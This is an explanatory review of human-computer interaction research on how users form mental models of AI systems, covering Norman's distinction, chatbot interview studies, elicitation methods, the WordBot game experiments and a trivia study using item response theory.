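# How users form mental models of AI systems, and what prompting reveals about a model's knowledge

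## What is a mental model of an AI system, and how is it measured?

A mental model of an AI system is a user's picture of what the system can do, what it will probably do next and sometimes what goes on inside it. The picture is usually incomplete and often partly wrong, but people rely on it when they decide which task to hand over, how to word a request and whether to check the answer. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed it for devices such as calculators and text editors. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, dates the term's steady growth in AI research from 2018.

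Users find it hard to form a mental model of chatbots such as ChatGPT because they see only a text box and replies, and learn what the system knows mostly by asking it questions. The accuracy of their mental model therefore depends on how they draw conclusions from the answers and on how much an answer can reveal about the system.

### Mental models and conceptual models

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1983) distinguished two descriptions of the thing a person uses, which he called the *target system*. A *conceptual model* is the description that teachers, designers, scientists or engineers work out, and it is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. A *mental model* is the description a user forms by using the system and keeps adjusting. It only has to work well enough to get the job done.

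Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and found that they understood these devices surprisingly poorly. Their mental models had large gaps and were unstable, because people forget the details of devices they haven't used for a while. They also confused similar devices, such as by attributing a feature of one calculator to another, and had trouble "running" their models, that is, working out in their heads what a device would do.

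The way people use the CLEAR button on pocket calculators shows why inaccurate mental models survive. The simplest calculator Norman studied had to be cleared before each new problem, and clearing everything took two presses. The more advanced ones didn't need clearing, but users pressed CLEAR several times on all of them, explaining that a press sometimes fails to register or that there were several registers to empty. Yet one person was reluctant to press the same button in the middle of a calculation, for fear of erasing stored numbers. Users had little reason to give up their false belief about clearing, because the habit worked on every calculator and an extra press took almost no effort.

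In Norman's notation, *t* is the target system, C(*t*) is the conceptual model of it, and M(*t*) is the user's mental model of it. A researcher who interviews the user produces C(M(*t*)), a reconstruction of what the user believes. That reconstruction may be inaccurate, and the user's beliefs may themselves be wrong about the system.

### A small conceptual model of a chatbot

Judging a user's mental model of ChatGPT requires a conceptual model to compare it with. ChatGPT and similar products run on large language models, which contain billions of numbers called *parameters*. *Training* adjusts these parameters. A computer feeds the model text from an enormous collection, has it predict each next word, and changes the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Further training, on people's ratings of replies and on tasks with checkable answers, turns the text predictor into a system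 that answers questions and follows instructions. Whatever the model retains of subjects such as chemistry or Portuguese grammar is spread across the parameters, so nobody can look up which topics it covers by opening a file.

In use, the text that the user types is the *prompt*. From it the model computes a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, every *token*, a word or a piece of one). The software draws one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is finished. With *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the words of the reply, each new word is a draw from a probability distribution:

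$$y_i \sim p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Because the model samples each word, the same prompt can produce different answers, and any single answer is only one of those it could have written. The model also generates text the same way whether the result is true or false, so a wrong answer can sound as fluent and confident as a right one. Such an answer is usually called a *hallucination*.

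*Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that people bring the wrong expectations to these systems, from older machines and from human teamwork. They expect the consistency of a calculator, which multiplies the same two numbers correctly every time, and they expect a system that can solve a hard problem to solve an easy one, as a colleague nearly always can. Neither expectation holds for language models, which do superbly on some tasks and fail on others that look no harder.

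A chatbot is also more than its language model. The facts in its replies may come from the model's parameters, a web search, or memory of past chats. For a web search, the software runs a query and pastes text from the results into the prompt before the model writes its reply. For memory, the software keeps notes or old conversations and copies the relevant ones into the new prompt. Neither search nor memory changes the parameters, although companies may also use customers' chats to train later versions, which does. So a correct answer about this morning's news shows that the search works, but is no evidence about what the model has stored in its parameters.

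Users find the memory function particularly hard to understand. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one person was unsure whether a memory function existed, another thought it was a way to upload documents, and an AI researcher had never used it.

### Beliefs about behaviour and beliefs about the inside

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) distinguish a user's *functional* understanding of how a system behaves from a *structural* understanding of how it works inside. For example, a user who notices that a chatbot makes up book references has functional understanding, while one who attributes this to word-by-word prediction has structural understanding. The distinction follows earlier work on a music recommender, and a study of a collaborative game later divided it more finely, into three parts.

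According to UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a set of undated course notes, functional models are good for everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks but are hard to acquire from use alone. Work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), summarised in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), fits this account. When ChatGPT produced nonsense, people with a computer-science background or long experience of language models thought it was an error and carried on. Novices thought the machine had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

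For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ordinary users in July and August 2023 about what they think happens inside a chatbot. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing chat, and most used these systems at least weekly. Each participant drew a diagram of how the system turns a message into a reply and explained it to the interviewer. Zhang and colleagues found three structural models, and one participant fitted none of them.

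- *Magic* (4 people). A message goes in, something happens, and a reply comes out.
- *Super searcher* (8 people). The system picks keywords out of the message, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. Some people expected hand-written rules or human staff to play a part.
- *Stochastic parrot* (6 people). A single trained model produces the reply word by word, partly by chance, from the message and the words already written.

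Only the parrot model comes close to the conceptual model above. All six people who held it were among the nine participants with technical backgrounds. Of the other three, two described magic and one described a searcher.

The searcher model is the most instructive of the errors. Someone who holds it will expect every sentence to have a source, and will expect the chatbot to return nothing when a question has no answer, although it may invent one. Most participants were using a version of ChatGPT that wrote from its parameters alone, so their belief was false. The Bing user held the same belief, but Bing chat did search the web. Many chatbots now do too, so the searcher model is partly right, depending on the product and the question.

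An accurate observation can also lead to a false belief about a system's structure. One participant noticed ChatGPT's answers improving during a conversation and concluded that each user has a personal model that learns from them. The answers more likely improved because the earlier messages were still part of the prompt.

A sample of 19 people is too small to show how common each belief is, and products have changed since 2023. Wang, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about chatbots and the services connected to them for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They found four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot within the wider system. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT and its third-party services than of Gemini and Google's own services, and they trusted the ChatGPT system more.

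### How researchers get at these beliefs

*Elicitation* is the general term for getting users to reveal their mental model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to testing how well people understand AI systems, compares elicitation methods and their weaknesses at length. Each of the most common methods can miss something different.

| Method | What the user does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
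| Interview | Answers questions about the system | Beliefs the interviewer does not think to ask about |
| Thinking aloud | Talks through their reasoning while using the system | Beliefs that the task never calls on |
| Drawing | Sketches the parts and how they connect | Whether the user can predict what the system will do |
| Rating scale | Scores their own understanding, confidence or trust | Actual understanding, which people tend to overestimate |
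| Prediction task | States what the system will do next | The reasons for the prediction, unless the user also explains them |

Interviews and drawing tasks can create the beliefs they are meant to record. One participant in the "magic" group told Zhang and colleagues, "I never thought about that before." That person drew their diagram in answer to the interviewer's question, and the idea in it may not have influenced how they used ChatGPT before the interview.

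On rating scales, people can report high trust in language models and high confidence in using them without understanding how the models work. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked people how much they trust the models' results and how confident they are that they can get the models to do what they want. It also gave some participants a short knowledge test, with questions on how a model generates text and how it typically selects the next word. The test has an advantage over self-rating because its questions have right answers.

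Researchers can score free explanations in a similar way. They break an expert's explanation into its concepts, the relations between them and its separate statements, then calculate what percentage of these also occur in the user's explanation. The percentage measures how complete the user's mental model is, but not whether the missing pieces matter. *Metrics for Explainable AI* uses the example of a car's cruise control, where the expert explanation contains ten concepts, seven relations and six statements. A driver can use cruise control well without knowing about one of the parts it describes, the magnet on the drive shaft.

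Prediction tasks come closest to testing what a mental model is for, which is anticipating what a system will do. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, see promise in following them with interviews, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends that users also state how confident they are in each prediction. Even an expert can't predict the exact wording of a generative model's sampled reply, so users have to predict some property of the reply instead, such as whether it will be correct or whether it will take account of something they wrote earlier.

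Good prediction and good explanation do not always go together. *Metrics for Explainable AI* cites a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or plainly wrong. In 2002, St.-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better. A researcher who used only one of the two measures would have misjudged what these people knew.

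Even a correct structural model may not help users with the task at hand. Rismani and colleagues showed 48 people one of two videos about a writing assistant. The functional video, about four minutes long, explained how to use it. The structural video, about nine minutes long, also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the software filters them. Participants then took a seven-question test, which included three questions on the assistant's inner workings. Afterward, they used the assistant to write a job application letter, and two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate grammar or spelling mistake.

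The structural group understood the system better and found it easier to use. Rismani and colleagues had expected this group to catch more mistakes too, and a pilot with eight people had suggested it would. In the main experiment, however, the structural group's letters contained more grammatical errors than the functional group's. Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as an explanation. Another possibility is that the functional group had more native English speakers (16 of 24, against 10 of 24 in the structural group). This difference was not statistically significant, but it could still have affected the number of grammatical errors. The experiment is better evidence that a knowledge test cannot replace a measure of behaviour than that understanding does harm.

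Chat logs are another source of evidence about users' mental models, and they record what people do when nobody is interviewing them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that 450 of 754 conversations about programming contained at least one request that suggested a misconception about the tool. But when someone asks for something the tool cannot do, the prompt alone doesn't show whether they believe it can or are just trying it out.

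### The 88-study review

Studies use many different methods to elicit mental models, so they may not all measure the same thing. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. For each study, they recorded how the researchers defined and elicited a mental model, what type of model the method presupposed, and what type of AI system was involved. They then looked for relations between these features.

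They found that some studies evaluate how well people understand one particular system, while others probe lay theories about a whole class of systems. They also found that the division into functional and structural models does not cover everything researchers look for, because some studies treat a mental model as an analogy or as a picture of the AI as a kind of person. "Magic" and "parrot" are analogies, even though Zhang and colleagues were asking about mechanism. Finally, they found that researchers choose methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their own community than on any theory of mental models, particularly in work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles.

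Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy derive nine practical guidelines from the review, meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and produce results that are easier to compare. The first finding also gives readers a reason to check which system a study covers. A result about what people think of "AI" in general need not hold for the chatbot they use every day, and even a careful study of one product is weak evidence about another.

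Sanchez, Yun and colleagues think that newer systems may make elicitation even harder, because AI agents now act for users across files, applications and the web. Their example is the .gitignore file, which lists the files that the version-control program Git should leave out of a project's shared history. A programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing. A general interview about how language models work would probably miss that belief, but a single question asking the programmer to predict which files the agent will open would reveal it.

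## Which parts of an AI system do users form beliefs about?

A user can be right about one aspect of an AI system and wrong about another. Someone may know that a chatbot is weak on local history and still wrongly expect it to remember last week's conversation. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020) divided such beliefs into three kinds, after two studies of people playing a word game with a computer. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, of Columbia University and IBM, published a shorter version a year later as *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* (2021). The three kinds are beliefs about:

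- *Global behaviour*: how the system acts across many outputs, for example whether it remembers earlier rounds.
- *Knowledge distribution*: how the system's knowledge is spread over topics, strong in some and weak in others.
- *Local behaviour*: how the system arrives at a single output, such as one hint.

The abstract of the 2021 version uses "global knowledge" and "local knowledge" for what the body of the paper calls global and local behaviour. The body's terms fit better, because remembering a round and choosing an antonym are behaviours rather than knowledge.

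### Passcode and WordBot

In the game Passcode, one player gives one-word hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. Both have to work out how their partner connects words, which makes the game a good setting for studying mental models. Gero and colleagues built an AI player for each role and focused their analysis on the hint-giver, WordBot.

WordBot was a neural network, far narrower than today's language models. The researchers first trained it on word associations, the words people think of when they hear another word. They also gave it access to a knowledge graph, a database of everyday facts stored as links between concepts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. WordBot played quite well but made some odd mistakes.

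WordBot's hints for the word "Paris" were worse than anyone who read that description would expect. It gave "city", "usa" and "plant", although the knowledge graph held plenty of facts about the French capital, including its cafes, boulevards and landmarks such as the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. Gero and colleagues concluded that WordBot appeared to have very poor knowledge of Paris, and that access to information does not show that a system uses it well.

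The hints "usa" and "plant" may instead have come from rarer senses of "Paris", which is also the name of a city in Texas and a genus of woodland plants. The researchers found that WordBot drew on several senses of a word. If it did so here, it had true facts but chose badly among them. Either way, the hints were no more useful to the guesser, and nothing in the design warned the guesser to expect them.

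For this reason, the researchers based their conceptual model of WordBot both on what they knew of its structure and training and on an analysis of the hints it gave in actual games.

| Part | What WordBot did |
|---|---|
| Global behaviour | Did not remember past rounds; rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess; had no explicit strategy for ordering hints |
| Knowledge distribution | Knew nothing about pop culture, which was not in its training data; was limited on geography (35% of hints bad) and decent on food and cooking (11% bad) |
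| Local behaviour | Gave synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11%; used several senses of a word; gave at least one hint that was not highly related to the target in 4% of games |

Nearly all of this is functional in Rismani and colleagues' sense, meaning that it describes what WordBot did but hardly describes how the network did it. The synonym and antonym figures are averages over many hints, but they count as local behaviour because they concern the link between one hint and one target. A guesser needs that link to interpret the hint on the screen.

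The percentages are less exact than they look, because the extended abstract doesn't define a bad hint. It is also hard to reconcile 35% of geography hints being bad with only 4% of games containing a hint that was not highly related to the target, unless geography words were rare or the two figures are based on different standards. The safer reading is that WordBot was clearly worse at geography than at food.

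### What players talked about

For the first study, Gero and colleagues recruited 11 people at IBM, with an average age of 22, who thought aloud while playing alone or in pairs. Not all worked on technology, though 64% had some exposure to coding. Each person or pair played five games as the guesser and five as the hint-giver, with up to ten guesses per game, and was then interviewed. The researchers sorted 100 relevant remarks into ten categories, called *codes*.

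| Code | Share of remarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies, distress, trust | 18% | Confusion at getting both "chill" and "hectic" as hints |
| Pattern seeking | 16% | Worry about missing a pattern in the hints |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 15% | Surprise that the AI could give antonyms |
| AI knowledge | 14% | Doubt that the AI would know nail polish smells |
| Memory and weighting | 12% | A decision to treat all four hints equally |
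| Steering | 10% | Wondering how to get the AI back on track |
| Need for explanation | 7% | A wish to know what the AI is |
| Reflection | 5% | Noticing a likeness to an earlier game |
| Personification | 3% | Hesitation between "them" and "it" |
| Perspective taking | 2% | The thought that a bot might hint "give" for "marriage" |

The shares add up to 102%, presumably because a few remarks received two codes.

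The remarks cover all three parts of the division. Doubts about nail polish concern the knowledge distribution, surprise at antonyms concerns local behaviour, and questions about memory concern global behaviour. This is expected, because the researchers used the remarks to develop their terms and to write the survey for the second study. The remarks are good evidence that players wonder about all three things without an interviewer prompting them. But other researchers might have grouped the same 100 remarks differently, so the remarks are weak evidence that this is the natural way to divide users' beliefs.

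### Anomalies and changes of mind

The most common code covers moments when the AI did something unexpected. A strange hint could mean either that the AI had made a mistake or that the player had misunderstood the hint. Some players were slow to blame the AI and kept justifying hints that clearly didn't help. A few felt stupid for not understanding. Others blamed the AI immediately and were slow to accept that they might have misread how it related words.

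Players often changed their mental model when they learned the target word. The hint "hectic" baffles a player who expects only synonyms, but it makes sense once the target turns out to mean something like "calm". The player then knows that WordBot gives antonyms and can use this in the next game. Players could learn this because they noticed that a hint did not fit and then saw the correct answer. A person who asks a chatbot an ordinary question often has no correct answer to check against, and may not notice a problem at all when the wrong answer sounds plausible.

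Gero and colleagues did not report how many beliefs changed in this way or how many of the new ones were true. Their evidence was what players said during the game or afterwards. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the moves in a game are also evidence and may reveal beliefs that players do not put into words.

Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, used both kinds of evidence to track how players' beliefs changed from round to round. Ten pairs of students, all with little or no knowledge of AI, played a drawing game against a neural network. One student drew a secret word, and the other had to guess it before the network did. To win, the pair needed drawings that a person could recognise and the network could not. Each pair played three matches of at least six rounds, with an interview after each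 match.

When something did not fit their beliefs, players made sense of it by comparison. Some compared the network with another system, such as a chess program that learns its opponent's moves. Some looked back at earlier rounds and asked how those drawings had differed. Others compared the network with themselves and decided that it did not see size and scale as people do.

One pair first believed that the network recognised basic shapes. They then wondered whether it used only the centre of the canvas, and tried drawing in the corners. Later they decided that it could predict a drawing from its first lines, and finally that it was learning their strategies. Each new belief credited the network with more ability. Villareale and colleagues did not score these beliefs for accuracy, so the changes do not necessarily mean that the pair understood the network better.

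Anomalies do not always change people's minds. In another pair, one player came to believe that the network used a confidence meter to narrow down its guesses. The partner, who had seen the same rounds, still said after the last match that the network takes images and learns from them.

The procedure probably made players change their minds more often than ordinary play would. Whenever a pair thought they had found an effective strategy, the researchers asked them not to use it in the next match, so that they would keep developing their ideas. Players who could keep using an effective strategy would have had less reason to look for another explanation.

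### Winners and losers

The second WordBot study measured beliefs in a larger group. Gero and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept the 89 who had made a genuine effort. In every game, WordBot gave the hints and the player had up to five guesses per word. Participants played five or ten rounds, using one of two word lists balanced for difficulty and topic, then answered a survey about how they thought WordBot worked.

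The number of rounds made no significant difference to any answer. The researchers then compared players who had won at least the median amount ("winners") with those who had won less ("losers"). In the results below, a higher score means stronger agreement. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if winners and losers did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below .05.

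| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | p-value | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints based on guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 | Rarely |
| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 | Never |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 | Knew nothing |
| Knows about geography and places | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 | Limited |
| Knows about food and cooking | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 | Decent |
| Gives many synonym hints | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 | 29% of the time |
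| Gives many antonym hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 | 11% of the time |

Gero and colleagues concluded that winners had the more accurate mental models, and that losers overestimated WordBot. The two groups differed most clearly in their beliefs about its global behaviour. Losers leaned towards believing that WordBot remembered past games and responded to their wrong guesses. Winners were mostly unsure or mildly doubtful, so they avoided the false belief without firmly concluding that WordBot did neither.

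None of the three questions about knowledge distribution shows a significant difference between the groups. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that players had not seen enough of the system. Players saw at most ten target words across several topics, so very few were about geography. How many hints a player would need to detect WordBot's weak topics is itself a statistical question. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the groups were equal, and the geography result came fairly close to significance (p = .09).

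Losers gave the higher average score on all seven statements, including the one about food and cooking, where WordBot was decent and a low score was no sign of accuracy. Most of the statements described WordBot as having an ability or habit that it lacked or showed only sometimes. A player who doubted WordBot in general, or who was less inclined to agree with survey statements, would therefore look better informed without having learned anything specific about it. Including more statements that were true of WordBot would have helped to separate knowledge from general doubt.

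The table reports seven tests, and each extra test raises the chance that at least one difference is due to chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common and rather strict remedy, divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about .007 here. None of the rounded p-values is below that. Three results at .02 or less are still more than one would expect from chance alone, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on them.

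### Why did winners have better estimates?

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because nobody can assign players to win. A better mental model may have produced the wins. A player who thinks each hint responds to the last wrong guess will pay most attention to the newest hint. WordBot rarely adjusted its hints this way, so older hints were just as useful, and a player who treated all hints equally had an advantage.

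Winning or losing may also affect what players believe about the AI. A correct guess confirms that the player understood the hints, whereas a losing player may end the round with several theories and no way to choose between them. Losers also saw more hints per round than winners, and probably more antonyms, because a lost round uses up all five guesses. They therefore saw more cases in which a new hint followed a wrong guess, which can look as if the AI is adjusting to the guess even when it isn't.

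Third, skill at word games or careful attention may have produced both the wins and the better answers. Gero and colleagues found that familiarity with word games, machine learning or coding did not predict how often people won, and neither did age, education or being a native English speaker. This is some evidence against the skill explanation, but familiarity is a rough measure of skill, and the survey did not measure attention.

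The researchers controlled the number of rounds, so it provides better evidence about cause. But their conclusion that playing more games did not make mental models more accurate is a little too strong, because they found only that five extra rounds made no detectable difference among 89 people. Players also took the survey only after the game, so the results do not show which beliefs they formed while playing and which they already held.

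To find out whether beliefs affect results, an experimenter has to give different people different beliefs. Rismani and colleagues did this with their two videos about a writing assistant, and their results show how small samples can mislead. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted contained grammatical errors, compared with 11% for the structural group. In the main experiment, the difference went in the opposite direction. In a similar experiment with Passcode, researchers could tell half the players before the first round that WordBot forgets everything and sometimes gives antonyms. If those players won more often, the case that better mental models produce wins would be much stronger.

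### Later uses of the three parts

Other researchers have adopted the division mainly to organise their own questions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses it to sort earlier studies. The studies it lists under knowledge distribution suggest that people judge what an AI knows partly from what they know themselves. Those under global behaviour suggest that people find it harder to learn when a system will fail if its errors are complex or partly random. Those under local behaviour suggest that people can predict single outputs, starting from their own abilities.

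For their own trivia experiment, however, Kelly and colleagues preferred two other quantities: how able people think the AI is, and how difficult they think a set of questions is for it. Users' beliefs about all three parts affect both judgments. For example, a user who thinks a system knows little about art will expect a low score on art questions. Expected scores are also more practical than ratings such as "knows about geography", because researchers can compare them directly with actual scores.

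Parakh, Bowers and Feigh's theory of mind workshop paper, *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, describes a planned study that applies the three parts to a military game. The player has 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send into attack and how many to keep for defence. One AI agent recommends a number for attack, and another recommends a number for defence. Half the participants will also see how confident each agent is. After every round, players will answer a questionnaire about all three parts of their mental model. The paper gives hypotheses but has no results yet.

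In their plan, Parakh and colleagues adapt the categories to a different task. In Passcode, global behaviour covered memory, adjustment and the order of hints. They widen it to include whether an agent is good at its job and whether it can recognise the limits of its own knowledge. They also count the question of whether the agents make more mistakes in particular situations, such as when two opponents are present, towards both knowledge distribution and local behaviour. Passcode's words fell into topics such as food and geography, but a decision about aircraft has no obvious topic, so it is hard to separate what a system "knows" from where it tends to fail.

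In *Conceptual Models as a Basis for a Framework for Exploring Mental Models*, Rezwana and Maher also start from an expert description of the system, in their case AI that creates things together with a user. The drawback is that researchers will mostly ask about what the experts thought worth describing.

Users also form beliefs about a system's human-like qualities, which a list of memory, topics and hints can leave out. In *It's our fault!* (Weitz, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2021), 117 people solved puzzles with the help of a chat program that followed fixed rules. On a questionnaire, they rated the program as intelligent and likeable but not very human. In their own words, some called it polite or calm, and others called it grumpy or frustrated. A belief that the program is grumpy does not fit comfortably under any heading on that list, although it may well affect how somebody words the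 next message. It belongs with the picture of AI as a kind of person, which *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* found in some of its 88 studies.

Weitz and colleagues are less clear about whether people overestimated the program, as the losers did with WordBot. They write in their abstract that users often did, but in their list of contributions they write that users identified its abilities correctly and still credited it with human motives.

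Beliefs about access are also missing. WordBot could not open files or act on a player's behalf, so players did not need to know what it could access. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues describe one such belief, a programmer's wrong assumption that a coding agent cannot read certain files. It could go under global behaviour, but only if that category included everything that does not fit elsewhere.

In 2020, the losing players' two main errors were believing that WordBot remembered past sessions and that it responded to what the user had just said. Many chatbots now do both, so the players' specific beliefs do not carry over to current systems. The distinction between the parts of a system has held up better.

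### A rival division: the task, the AI and oneself

Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, also propose a three-part division, but theirs covers a wider area. They argue that people who make final decisions at work after receiving an AI system's recommendations need three mental models. The *domain* model covers the task and what the data mean. The *information processing* model covers how the AI turns data into recommendations and when these are reliable. The third, *complementarity awareness*, covers how the person's own strengths and weaknesses compare with the AI's.

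Their example is an engineer whose AI system reports an anomaly in a factory. The engineer understands that the system has reacted to a sudden fall in temperature followed by a slow rise (information processing). From experience, the engineer recognises this pattern as the effect of opening windows in winter, which has nothing to do with product quality (domain). The engineer also knows that human judgement is better than the system's in such cases (complementarity awareness), and so dismisses the alert.

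All three parts found with WordBot fall within the second of these models. The two proposals therefore conflict less than one might expect from two lists of three, as some examples show.

| A user's belief | Division by Gero and colleagues | Division by Holstein and Satzger |
|---|---|---|
| "It forgets earlier conversations" | Global behaviour | Information processing |
| "It is weak on geography" | Knowledge distribution | Information processing |
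| "It picked that hint because it is an antonym" | Local behaviour | Information processing |
| "A dip in temperature can mean an open window" | None | Domain |
| "I judge these cases better than it does" | None | Complementarity awareness |

The wider division explains why an accurate picture of the AI may not be enough. Knowing that a system gives bad answers to a third of geography questions is little help to a user who would get half of them wrong and can't check the answers. Following the system could still be the better choice. The narrower division is more useful for finding out what a user has misunderstood about the system, because a single score for "information processing" would mix beliefs about memory with beliefs about geography.

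Holstein and Satzger also propose a way to improve each mental model. Context about the data should improve the domain model, explanations of the AI's reasoning should improve the information processing model, and feedback on results should improve complementarity awareness. They derived these proposals from existing theories and did not test them. They recognise that each could backfire. For instance, feedback on a few unrepresentative cases could make people more confident without making them better at deciding when to overrule the system.

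## Do users' beliefs become more accurate with repeated rounds?

Gero and colleagues found no evidence that WordBot players who had seen ten rounds understood it better than players who had seen five. But they asked about beliefs only once, after the game, so they could not measure how each player's beliefs changed. Kelly and colleagues could measure change because they asked each participant to estimate a partner's score 16 times, and they told most participants the true score every time.

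### A trivia experiment with matched partners

Kelly and colleagues recruited 203 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk in January 2023. Each person completed four rounds of trivia, and each round had one set of 12 multiple-choice questions on each of four topics: the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner who had answered the same questions. They could earn a bonus of up to $2 for estimating the partner's score accurately.

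The partner was either an "AI system" or another person with a name such as Caitlin. Two-thirds of participants saw both true scores after giving their estimates. The rest received no feedback, so their estimates show what people expect of an AI when they have no evidence about it.

To compare beliefs about AI and people fairly, the researchers needed AI and human partners that performed equally well. They took the human scores from the five best and five worst players in a pilot study of 34 people. They ran six language models on the same questions and, for each topic, chose one that did about as well as the best players and one that did about as well as the worst.

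| Correct answers | Accurate human | Accurate AI | Inaccurate human | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of art | 75.4% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Video games | 73.8% | 72.9% | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Cities | 71.3% | 70.8% | 33.8% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | 90.0% | 89.6% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

Averaged over the four topics, the accurate AI and human partners were each about 78% accurate, and the inaccurate ones were each about 44% accurate. If participants consistently rated the AI higher, it was therefore because of their expectations of AI rather than better performance.

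Without feedback, participants on average expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves on a 12-question set, but expected another human to score only 0.8 points higher. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they also lowered their estimate for a human partner, but they expected about the same score from the AI whether they had found the questions easy or hard.

With feedback, participants' estimates of the partner changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate human, and the difference for inaccurate partners was about 0.2 points. Both differences are much smaller than the 2.2 points in the group without feedback, so repeated feedback removed most but not all of the advantage people gave the AI.

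Feedback improved participants' estimates of their own scores far less than their estimates of the partner's. The inaccurate partners scored about three points lower than the average participant, yet after 16 sets participants still predicted similar scores for themselves and the partner. Someone who believes this could hand questions to a partner who is worse at them, even with a fairly good idea of the partner's score.

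### Item response theory

Average estimates don't show whether participants learned what the AI was good at or only how good it was overall. To find out, Kelly and colleagues used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that researchers developed for educational tests. A score of nine out of 12 means more on a hard test than on an easy one, so the theory gives each person an ability and each test a difficulty, and treats the score as a noisy function of the difference:

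$$x_{i,j} = f(a_i - d_j)$$

Here *x* is the score of person *i* on question set *j*, *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the set's difficulty. The function *f* works in two steps. It first turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_j)}}$$

It then adds random variation and converts the result into a whole-number score from 0 to 12. The most likely score is six when ability equals difficulty (*p* = 0.5), nine when ability is one unit higher (*p* ≈ 0.73), and 11 when ability is two units higher.

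Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer estimates them together from everyone's scores. If most people do badly on a set, the set is probably hard. If someone does well even on the hard sets, that person probably has high ability.

Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to what participants *believed* about their partner:

$$x^{o}_{i,j} = f(a^{o}_i - d^{o}_j)$$

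The small *o* stands for "other". With this label, *x* is the score participant *i* thinks the partner got, *a* is the ability they think the partner has, and *d* is how hard they think the set was for the partner. These values describe the participant's mental model rather than the AI, so two people with the same AI partner can have different values of *a*.

The researchers then compared two versions. One represented each participant's view of the partner's ability with a single value, and the other used four values, one for each topic. They fitted both versions without each participant's last four estimates, then checked how well each version predicted those estimates. They measured this by *held-out log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability each version gave to participants' actual estimates. Values closer to zero are better.

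| Version, for AI partners | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 scores equally likely | −2.56 | 8% |
| One perceived ability | −1.82 | 16% |
| One perceived ability per topic | −1.72 | 18% |

Assuming separate abilities for different topics improved the predictions only slightly, but two other standard measures and the results for human partners also supported this assumption. Participants had therefore noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others.

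Kelly and colleagues used the same approach to test whether people judge a partner by starting from themselves. For human partners, the best-fitting version assumed that participants started from their own ability, adjusted it up or down, and expected the partner to find the same sets hard. For AI partners, the best version after feedback assumed that participants judged the AI's ability and the difficulty it would have with each set separately from their own. But its advantage was small (−2.13 against −2.18), and without feedback the version that started from participants' own ability fitted better for AI partners too. A version in which participants expected the AI to do as well as they did predicted worse than treating all 13 scores as equally likely.

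### The expectation that an AI is equally able across topics

The version with four abilities also shows how strongly people's beliefs about the AI's abilities in different topics are correlated. If the correlation between art and cities is high, participants who think the AI is good at art also tend to think it is good at cities, though they may expect different scores in the two. For example, someone can believe that an AI is always somewhat better at mathematics and still raise or lower all four estimates together.

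These correlations were much higher for AI partners than for human ones, although the partners' true abilities were correlated to a similar degree. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Participants treated the AI as having something closer to one overall ability, even after seeing its scores in each topic.

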